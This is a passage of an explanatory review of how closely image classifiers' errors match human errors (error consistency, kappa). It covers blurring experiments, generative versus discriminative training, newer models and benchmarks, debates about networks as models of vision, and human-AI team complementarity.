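Over all 17 sets, models with high accuracy did not always have a high κ. Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 models but ranked 45th on κ. The large transformer ViT-L ranked 12th on κ when trained on 1.3 million images and 20th when trained on 14 million, although the extra images made it more accurate.

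### How much of this is accuracy

This split may arise partly because a difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be. If a person gets 75 percent of the pictures right, a model's largest possible κ with that person is 0.15 when the model gets 20 percent right, 0.67 at 60 percent and 0.50 at 90 percent. The weakest models on the five sets scored only about 20 percent, so some of the rise in κ on those sets was almost inevitable.

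But differences in accuracy probably don't explain why κ was so low on the twelve sets. Many models had about the same average accuracy there as people. Even a model that gets 80 percent right could reach a κ of 0.74 with a person who gets 70 percent right, and no model came near that. The accuracy gap may be much larger in some individual conditions, but probably not in enough of them to account for such low scores.

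The κ rankings of the adversarially trained networks, all copies of ResNet-50, are even harder to explain by accuracy. The copy without this training came 40th, and the one trained most strongly came fifth, although its average accuracy was lower and further from the human value. Some of the improvement must come from the conflict images, where the adversarially trained networks chose the shape more often and so more of their answers counted as correct, but those images are only one of the 17 sets. Another possible reason is that robust networks rely more on low spatial frequencies, as research cited by Wolff and colleagues suggests.

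### The dispute over Imagen

Most image classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of each label given a picture. A generative model learns what pictures are like and can produce new ones. Imagen, a Google system that makes pictures from text, starts with random noise and removes it step by step. Researchers can turn Imagen into a classifier by adding noise to a test picture and checking which category name best helps it remove the noise.

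Jaini, Clark and Geirhos tested Imagen in this way in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023). Its κ with people was 0.31, the highest reported until then, and its shape bias was 0.99. They suggested that these results might come from generative training itself or from the noise used in Imagen's training. The question matters to vision scientists, who disagree about whether the brain recognises objects by passing signals forward from the eyes or by comparing them with an internal model of the world. If generative training made a machine's errors more like people's, that would be some evidence for the internal model.

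Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks each picture from 224 × 224 pixels to 64 × 64, which removes fine detail. To test whether this could explain the result, they shrank pictures to 64 × 64, enlarged them again and gave them to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an ordinary discriminative model. They also tried blurring the pictures instead of resizing them. They did not retrain the model.

| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
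| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average person | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large transformer | 0.26 | 0.87 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP, unaltered pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken pictures | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures (σ = 2.5) | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 73% |

Shrinking the pictures was enough to raise OpenCLIP's κ above Imagen's, and it closed about four-fifths of the gap in shape bias. A model therefore doesn't need generative training to make errors as human-like as Imagen's. The experiment doesn't fully explain Imagen's score, because nobody has tested Imagen on full-sized pictures. Other features of Imagen may have lowered its κ, since OpenCLIP scored higher once its pictures were shrunk.

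Wolff and colleagues also respond to the suggestion about training noise. Jaini and colleagues had raised a ResNet-50's shape bias to 0.78 by training it with the kind of noise used to train Imagen. Wolff and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-101 reached 0.80 without extra training when the pictures were blurred with σ = 3.

Blurring or shrinking the pictures raised κ for nearly all the models Wolff and colleagues tested, including convolutional networks, transformers and Noisy Student. As the blur increased, κ usually rose to a peak and then fell, while shape bias kept rising. κ rose more for OpenCLIP models that divide pictures into 14-pixel patches than for those that use 32-pixel patches, perhaps because smaller patches make a model rely more on fine texture.

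The blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78 percent to the human level of 72, which by itself makes a higher κ possible. However, Imagen had nearly the same accuracy as people and a κ of only 0.31. Extra errors also don't raise κ unless enough of them fall on images that people get wrong. If OpenCLIP had lost the six points through random errors, its κ would have fallen from 0.28 to about 0.24. Its κ with the blur was 0.37. If the averages are treated as coming from a single condition, this means that for every six errors the blur added, the model and a person shared about four more failures, compared with about one if the errors had been random. As a further check, Wolff and colleagues tried high-pass filters, and the strong ones greatly reduced accuracy and gave low values of κ.

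This sensitivity to picture size also makes benchmarks harder to compare. Brain-Score uses the same pictures as the model-vs-human benchmark but shrinks them by adding a grey border to fit a standard field of view. According to Wolff and colleagues, the two benchmarks' κ scores therefore don't match.

### What people can see in 200 milliseconds

Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because human vision also loses detail. The optics of the eye blur the image slightly, and the spacing of the light receptors and the first stages of neural processing remove more detail. Vision scientists measure the combined effect by showing people a pattern of stripes and lowering its contrast until they can barely detect it. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by that lowest contrast.

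When people have plenty of time to look, they are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. If the stripes appear only briefly, people become relatively better at seeing broad ones, so early vision acts more like a low-pass filter. In the model-vs-human experiments, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, while the models received every pixel at full sharpness.

To calculate sensitivity at 200 milliseconds, Wolff and colleagues start from measurements that Donald Kelly published in 1979, using moving and flickering stripes. A picture that appears and disappears contains a mixture of flicker frequencies, so they combine people's sensitivity to all of them:

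sensitivity(f, T) = √( ∫ S(f, t)² × T² sinc²(πtT) dt )

Here f is the spatial frequency, t is the flicker frequency, S is Kelly's sensitivity at those two frequencies, and T is the viewing time of 0.2 seconds. The sinc term gives the strength of each flicker frequency in a flash of that length. They then fitted a Gaussian blur to the resulting curve, giving more weight to the low frequencies that dominate photographs.

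The best fit had a σ of about 2.5 pixels, which was also the blur that gave the highest κ. A blur of this size halves the contrast of stripes that repeat every 13 pixels. The two values actually match slightly less closely, because the calculation assumes pictures 256 pixels wide. Geirhos and colleagues had cropped the pictures to 224 pixels across the same 3 degrees of the visual field, which would move the best fit to about 2.2 pixels.

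A more serious worry is that Wolff and colleagues tuned the blur strength on the benchmark itself, so 0.37 is probably a little higher than the model would score with new people and pictures. The learned filter is more exposed to this problem. It has 12,544 adjustable values, one for each combination of horizontal and vertical frequency, and the researchers fitted and scored it on the same set of fewer than 12,000 pictures.

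A program adjusted the filter so that OpenCLIP would be right on the pictures that an ideal imitator of the participants should get right, and wrong on the others. Penalties kept the filter smooth and pushed most of its values towards zero, which limited how much it could fit noise in the data. The result was again a low-pass filter. Despite having many more adjustable values, it scored only 0.01 higher than a blur with a single setting, so a simple blur is probably close to the best that any fixed filter can do for this model. The score of 0.38 shouldn't count as a record because it wasn't confirmed on separate test data.

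A third filter best addresses the worry about tuning. Wolff and colleagues applied the contrast sensitivity curve directly to the pictures. The curve comes from decades-old experiments with stripes, and nobody had adjusted it to fit the benchmark. It gave a κ of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the result of the best blur.

This makes it likely that the benefit of blurring is real, but the explanation is less certain. Contrast sensitivity describes the faintest patterns people can detect, and much of the detail in an ordinary photograph is well above that threshold. People may therefore see more fine detail in 200 milliseconds than the contrast sensitivity curve suggests, but use it less than models do. Blurring would help whether people cannot see the detail or see it and use it less.

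Varying the viewing time would help distinguish the two explanations. If the sensitivity account is right, the best blur should be stronger for pictures shown for 50 milliseconds and weaker for those shown longer. Shorter times avoid the problems that longer ones bring, such as eye movements and too few errors, and Klein, Brendel and Wichmann have already collected suitable human answers.

### Changing the training instead

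Blurring the test images takes little effort, but it leaves the trained model unchanged. Other researchers have tried to make models' errors more like humans' by changing the training data or the training method.

More training data helped some models in 2021. The three networks ranked just below CLIP on κ were all BiT models trained on 14 million images. But scale seems to have stopped helping since then. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 was trained on about two billion captioned images, compared with the original CLIP's 400 million, and its κ is still 0.28. ViT-22B has 22 billion parameters and a κ of 0.26. Both are more accurate than the 2021 CLIP model.

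Geirhos and colleagues suggest a reason why the content of the training data matters more than a network's design. A training set contains shortcuts, such as a background that usually goes with one category, and different networks may all learn the same ones. If so, two copies of one design should make different errors after training on different images, and two designs should make similar errors after training on the same images. Both predictions held. The errors of two copies of one network, one trained on ImageNet and the other on stylised ImageNet, agreed much less than those of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two designs trained on the same images. On this view, training on more photographs of the same kind would not necessarily make a model's errors more like human errors.

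Training networks on blurred pictures has worked less well than blurring the pictures at test time. Jang and Tong (2024) trained convolutional networks to cope with blur, and Wolff and colleagues report that κ was slightly higher for these than for standard networks but stayed well below 0.2. They suggest that a network trained on blurred pictures becomes better at recognising them, which changes its errors. Blurring at test time removes information that the model would otherwise use, whereas blurring during training teaches it to manage without that information. The comparison is not quite fair, since OpenCLIP had a higher κ to begin with. A fairer test would use the same network for both methods.

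Lu and colleagues (2025) used what they call a developmental visual diet, which imitates how a child's vision matures. The pictures start blurred and become sharper during training. Wolff and colleagues describe the resulting shape bias as competitive with that of other models. However, a high shape bias doesn't imply a high κ. ViT-22B has a shape bias of 0.87, far above OpenCLIP's 0.60 on unaltered pictures, but its κ is slightly lower.

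The most direct test of generative training is *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026). Imagen and OpenCLIP differ in design, size and training data as well as training goal, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the goal. Chang Ortega and colleagues therefore trained one network design in eleven ways, using a type of model that can learn both goals at once.

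An ordinary classifier produces a score for each category, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. In a joint energy-based model, the same scores also measure how likely the picture itself is. If s(x, y) is the score for category y on picture x, then:

p(y | x) = exp(s(x, y)) / Σ exp(s(x, y′))

p(x) ∝ Σ exp(s(x, y′))

The sums run over all categories y′. The first formula is the discriminative part, and the second is the generative part. Training maximises a mixture of the two:

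α × log p(x) + (1 − α) × log p(y | x)

The researchers increased α in steps of 0.1 from 0, which gives a purely discriminative network, to 1. They also rescaled the generative part during training so that neither part would overwhelm the other.

On the distorted pictures, κ was highest for intermediate mixtures. Shape bias rose with α, and the best mixed networks reached nearly 0.7. All the networks had a lower κ than the image generators Imagen and Stable Diffusion, but those were trained on far more data.

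Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that human-like vision needs a balance between generative and discriminative goals. The low score at the generative end is weak evidence for this, because a network with α = 1 is never trained on labels, so nothing links its outputs to particular categories. The better evidence is that the mixed networks had a higher κ than the purely discriminative one, which suggests that some generative training helps when the design and the data stay the same.

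This is compatible with the results on blurring, which showed only that generative training is unnecessary. The two methods may work for the same reason. When Chang Ortega and colleagues used their more generative networks to change conflict images step by step into ones the networks scored as more likely, fine texture faded and the overall shape remained. Generative training might therefore make a network rely less on fine detail, much as blurring does. Blurring the pictures for all eleven networks would test this. If the mixed networks then lost their advantage, it probably came from relying less on detail.

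### Model families at different levels of difficulty

Xu and colleagues compared 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models such as CLIP. They ranked the models by alignment ratio, which measures how much a model agrees with people relative to how much people agree with each other.

| Difficulty for people | Ranking of the families |
| --- | --- |
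| Near-OOD (moderate loss of accuracy) | Vision-language models and convolutional networks ahead of transformers |
| Far-OOD (steep loss of accuracy) | Vision-language models and transformers ahead of convolutional networks |

One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but the abstract and the results agree with the table.

The families also differed in which distortions they did well on. In the near-OOD regime, transformers had a higher κ than convolutional networks only on blurred pictures. In the far-OOD regime, vision-language models did exceptionally well on blur and transformers did well on all three kinds of eidolon distortion, while convolutional networks had a κ close to 0 on blur and uniform noise. Models from the same family had more similar profiles across distortions than models from different families, especially in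 the far-OOD regime.

Xu and colleagues attribute the rankings to the features each family uses. Convolutional networks depend heavily on texture, which survives mild distortion but not severe distortion. Transformers depend less on texture, so they can still use coarse information when the detail is gone.

Accuracy may explain much of the same pattern. On moderately strong noise in 2018, a standard convolutional network performed at chance while people recognised almost half of the pictures, and at accuracies like those κ can't exceed 0.15. In the near-OOD regime, accuracy could instead limit κ for transformers, because they are often more accurate than people there. If people get 80 percent right and a transformer gets 95 percent right, κ can be at most 0.35. Dividing by the agreement between people doesn't correct for this. But accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since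 convolutional networks also had very low misclassification agreement in the far-OOD regime, and that measure includes only pictures that both observers got wrong.

Xu and colleagues also count EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the transformers, so the model families are not cleanly separated. The vision-language models were trained on far more images than most of the others, so their good results could come from the extra images rather than from learning with captions.

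### Newer benchmarks and newer models

LAION-C offers little evidence that recent models' errors have become more like people's. Li and colleagues report a κ between models and people of 0 to 0.4 in the main text, but 0.15 to 0.45 in an appendix caption. They note that the range is similar to that for older models on older images, even though accuracy has improved greatly.

These values are hard to compare with those from the 2021 benchmark because people had much longer to look at each picture and there is no κ between people to compare with the models' scores. Li and colleagues also say they compared each model with a single list of all the human answers. If that list mixes mild and severe distortions, pooling them will by itself raise κ.

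Some newer models do much better on silhouettes. The table shows some of the κ scores from the 2026 comparison by Athreya and Malladi.

| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average person | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
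| SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures | 38.8% | 0.188 |

Of the 34 models that beat human accuracy, four commercial models agreed with people at least as much as people agreed with each other. The other 30 typically reached about 78 percent of the human value. Accuracy was a poor guide to this agreement (κ). Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 got almost the same number of silhouettes right, but κ was 0.2 lower for Opus 4.8, the newer model, so newer versions don't necessarily match human errors more closely.

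The four high scores need some caution because they come from only 80 pictures. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human value, and the best of 45 noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. GPT-5.4 Pro gave no usable answer to six pictures, which Athreya and Malladi left out. They also compared each person with the average of the other nine and got values from 0.313 to 0.616, so Opus 4.6 is about as typical of the group as the most typical people in it. Silhouettes are among the five sets on which models already made more human-like errors in 2021, so a good result on them is weak evidence about noise or low contrast.

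### Has any model come close to human agreement?

On the whole 2021 benchmark, OpenCLIP with blurred pictures reaches 86 percent of the level of agreement between people, and on silhouettes four models reach or pass the human level. Xu and colleagues call agreement between people "a ceiling that no model approaches", which no longer holds for every model. They tested 31 models on pictures without extra blur and did not include the newest commercial systems.

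However, OpenCLIP's κ of 0.37 with blurred pictures is only a little over half of 0.674, the highest possible value that Wolff and colleagues calculated for the benchmark. The model now has the same average accuracy and shape bias as people, so the remaining differences appear only when researchers compare answers picture by picture.

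## When human-like errors are worth having

Whether high error consistency (κ) with people is useful depends on the model's purpose. A vision scientist hopes that shared errors indicate a shared way of recognising objects, while an engineer who pairs a model with a human inspector may prefer a model that fails on different pictures than the inspector does.

### From errors to strategies

Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. For example, suppose one observer recognises animals by their outlines and another by their fur. If thick fog hides both cues in some pictures, both observers fail on those pictures and their κ is 1, even though they use different cues.

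Geirhos and colleagues' claim that a κ of zero implies different strategies is less secure. It would hold for two sorting programs, which give the same output every time, but people also make errors through lapses and bad luck. If all the pictures are equally hard, even two people who see in exactly the same way will have a κ of about 0.

Unequal accuracy has a similar effect. Two people might use the same cues, but one has sharper eyesight and recognises 90 percent of the pictures, while the other recognises only 40 percent, all of them pictures the first person also recognises. Their κ would be 0.14, the highest value possible at those accuracies, so a researcher who looked only at κ would mistake the closest possible match for a poor one.

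A low κ is therefore evidence of different strategies only if noise and accuracy can't explain it. They probably can't on the 2021 benchmark, because κ between people is 0.43 and several models are about as accurate as people.

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) proposes a thought experiment that would give stronger evidence. One set of pictures would combine objects seen from slightly unusual angles with adversarial images, which are photographs with tiny changes calculated to fool a network. People would recognise nearly all of them and networks almost none. A second set would contain distorted pictures that people consistently get wrong and networks get right. Neither people nor networks could then be a weaker version of the other. The researchers would need to confirm the second set with new participants, because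 some pictures chosen for their low human scores would have scored low by chance.

### Models as theories of vision

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that even perfect agreement with humans would not show that a model works the way human vision does. They borrow the example of a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but works in a completely different way.

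They also describe an experiment in which Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on photographs with an added patch of pixels. The position of the patch indicated the category, so the network could ignore the object. The researchers then checked whether the same pairs of pictures produced similar responses in the network and in recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. When they placed the patches close together for categories that produced similar responses in the monkeys' brains, the network scored about as high on this comparison as one trained on the objects themselves.

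This is a serious problem for scores based on brain recordings. It matters less for κ, because a network that relied on the patches would have to guess on pictures without them. Bowers and colleagues cite the low κ between people and networks to support their position.

Bowers and colleagues object more broadly to averaging results across experiments. A controlled experiment changes one property of the pictures, such as texture, to test a hypothesis about what observers use. Several of the benchmark's 17 image sets came from such experiments, but Brain-Score averages over the sets, and the average doesn't show whether a model relies on shape or texture, or how to improve it. Benchmarks of this kind also exclude theories that can't take a photograph as input, such as recognition by components, which Bowers and colleagues credit with explaining many psychological findings about human object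 recognition.

Controlled tests can reveal differences that are not visible in an overall score. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a network that seemed to do as well as people until experimenters kept an object's parts the same but swapped the upper and lower ones. People then classified the object differently, but the network did not. *MindSet* (2024) offers a toolbox for running such psychology experiments on networks.

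Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) argue in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, a direct reply to Bowers and colleagues, that "an explanation without prediction cannot be trusted". A model that accepts any picture has to give an answer, which makes it easier to refute. They add that, for many of the effects networks fail to reproduce, no other model that works on real pictures succeeds either. They also regard the failures as temporary, since some newer networks have robustness and shape bias that earlier ones lacked.

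The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wichmann and Geirhos call networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of rapid object recognition, and accept that they predict much better than they explain. The two sides disagree mainly over how much a network trained to label photographs should be faulted for not reproducing other findings about human vision. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, trace such disputes to uncertainty about which human functions a model has to reproduce. For example, until researchers settle whether a model of object recognition should also see visual illusions, they can't agree on whether failing to see them refutes it.

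The objection to averaging applies more to leaderboards than to κ itself. In a controlled experiment, Wolff and colleagues tested a specific idea about fine detail by blurring OpenCLIP's pictures, leaving the model unchanged, and measuring κ. Researchers can also choose pictures that people systematically misjudge, as *Distinguishing mirror from glass* did for shiny and transparent materials. Several networks were more accurate than people, but even the model optimised to resemble people matched average human behaviour on those pictures less well than individual people did.

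### Human tolerance as a requirement

The developers of a driverless car need to decide how much frost or blur its vision system must cope with, even if they don't care how people see. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases this limit on human performance: if a change to a picture doesn't affect people's decisions, it should not affect the system's.

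They put all distortions on a common scale called visual change. It is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. Otherwise it is 1 minus the picture's visual information fidelity, a standard estimate of image quality relative to the original. About 2,000 online participants then saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. For each of eight distortions, Hu and colleagues estimated a threshold as follows:

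1. They took 1,000 pairs of original and distorted pictures, with five people's answers for each picture, and grouped the pairs by visual change.
2. They calculated human accuracy in each group and smoothed the results.
3. They set the threshold at the point where accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals.

The threshold for frost was 0.84. A system meets the requirement if it is at least as accurate on pictures with frost up to that level as on the originals. A second requirement is that the system keeps the answer it gave to the original, which can be checked without correct labels. People's answers stayed stable up to a visual change of 0.91 for frost.

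These thresholds depend on the size of the study and the images used. A small drop in accuracy is statistically significant only if there are enough answers, so a study with fewer participants would tend to find that people tolerate more distortion. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, the threshold for frost was 0.61.

To check a system, a program draws 200 batches of 50 pictures, distorts them by random amounts within the tolerated range, and measures the loss of accuracy. The system passes if:

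average loss + 1.645 × standard deviation of the loss ≤ 0

ResNet-50 lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy with Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. Adding 1.64 standard deviations to the loss, for 95 percent confidence, gives 1.45 points, so it failed. None of the 13 networks passed at that confidence level, but the test was strict. With the same standard deviation, a network would have to score a full point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones. ResNet-50 couldn't do this because it already scored 99.5 percent on the clean ones. Larger batches would make the test fairer.

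Both requirements are weaker than the standard implied by the paper's title. A system can meet both while failing on pictures that everyone recognises, provided it gets enough others right, because the test doesn't compare its errors with people's. A program that labels every picture a car never changes its answer and loses no accuracy when frost is added, so developers also need to set a minimum accuracy.

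A stricter version would require the system to correctly identify every picture that people reliably recognise, while still allowing it to succeed where people fail. κ counts those successes as disagreement, so it is a poor target for a system meant to be accurate.

### Why teams benefit from different errors

Suppose that a person and a model each get 20 percent of pictures wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the pictures. If their errors coincide, both are wrong on 20 percent. At these accuracies, the general formula is:

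share both wrong = 0.04 + 0.16κ

Raising κ from 0.28 to 0.43 would therefore increase the share of pictures that both the person and the model get wrong, from 8.5 to 10.9 percent.

Designers of human–AI teams often assume that human and model errors are independent. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) considers this plausible for easy cases, where human mistakes are rare and resemble random noise, but says the assumption fails when people and models share systematic weaknesses. On distorted pictures, κ is usually above 0, so 4 percent would be too optimistic.

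The benefit also depends on knowing whether to believe the person or the program when they disagree. With independent errors, exactly one of them is right on 32 percent of the pictures. Always choosing the right one would raise the team's accuracy to 96 percent, but tossing a coin would leave it at 80 percent. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can improve simply by always following a more accurate program, which raises the question of why they are involved at all. A team that beats both the unaided person and the program is therefore a stronger result than one that beats only the unaided person.

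In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) asked 145 people to sort pictures distorted by phase noise into sixteen categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. They then used a statistical model to combine each person's answers with those of a network or another person. The model estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between people and networks, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These correlations describe how strongly the observers favour each label, so they are not comparable with κ.

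Their theory shows why the lower correlation helps. Let d be the strength of an observer's evidence for the right label, relative to its noise, and let ρ be the correlation between two observers. The strength of their combined evidence, r, is given by:

r² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

For two equally good observers, this simplifies to r = d√(2 / (1 + ρ)). With the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions, combining a person and a network (ρ = 0.33) gives evidence 23 percent stronger than one observer's. The gain is 11 percent for two people (ρ = 0.62) and 8 percent for two networks (ρ = 0.71).

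The advantage disappears if one partner is much weaker. By the same formula, a person paired with a network outperforms both a pair of people and a pair of networks only if the network's d is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. Within that range, a network that is less accurate than people can still be a better partner for a person than a second person. AlexNet, the weakest network, was not always a better partner than a second person.

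Confidence ratings improved how the statistical model weighed the two observers' answers. At the strongest noise level, human–network pairs were right on 74.8 percent of pictures when the model used both observers' confidence and their typical errors, and on 63.6 percent when it used only their answers.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit with CIFAR-10 in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*. Their thirteen networks scored between 84.5 and 90.0 percent, and the human labellers about 82 percent. But people were more accurate on the pictures where the networks had low confidence, and a simple method of combining people with networks beat people alone, networks alone and pairs of networks. The networks had learned from the labellers' answers, including the mistakes, but made different errors, possibly because their training methods were designed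 to resist labelling mistakes.

The pattern also appears outside vision. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people scored 62.5 percent and an AI model scored 65.3 percent when judging evaluation items on topics such as bias and fairness. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models. A referee who always chose correctly between two judgments would have scored 78 to 79 percent with a human group and a model, and 74.9 percent with the two models.

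No real team has a perfect referee, and the pairs in Steyvers and colleagues' study answered separately, with a program combining their answers. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues' review *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026) describes the evidence on actual collaboration as mixed and highly dependent on context. Teams can do better than people or AI alone if people know when to rely on the AI, but over-reliance can make the team do worse than either.

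### Errors that people can anticipate

The main argument for human-like errors is that people may know when to expect them. A driver who can barely see through fog will expect the car's cameras to work poorly too, but has no reason to expect them to fail on a clear road.

Which pictures a model gets wrong matters most when people can't check everything. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 pictures look hard to a person, and that the person recognises 40 percent of those and all of the others. Model A gets 200 of the hard pictures wrong, regardless of which ones the person recognises. Model B gets 200 of the easy ones wrong. The person corrects a model's error whenever they check the picture and recognise it. The table shows how many errors remain.

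| | Person checks every picture | Person checks only hard-looking pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 120 | 120 |
| Model B | 0 | 200 |

Model B works better with someone who checks every picture. Model A is safer with a supervisor who looks only when a picture seems difficult, even though the supervisor can't correct most of its errors.

There is little evidence that people anticipate human-like errors better than other errors. κ measures whether a person and a model fail on the same pictures, but not whether the person could have predicted the model's failure. Wichmann and Geirhos cite an experiment in which people could sometimes anticipate networks' answers to adversarial patterns. Those are among the least human-like errors that networks make, so people can evidently predict some mistakes they would not make themselves. Users might therefore learn to predict a model's errors even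 when those errors are not human-like.

A direct test would compare two models with similar accuracy but different κ, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on the silhouettes. Experimenters could show people the silhouettes and ask which ones each model would get wrong. Each model failed on fewer than 20 of the 80 silhouettes, so a convincing test would need a larger set.
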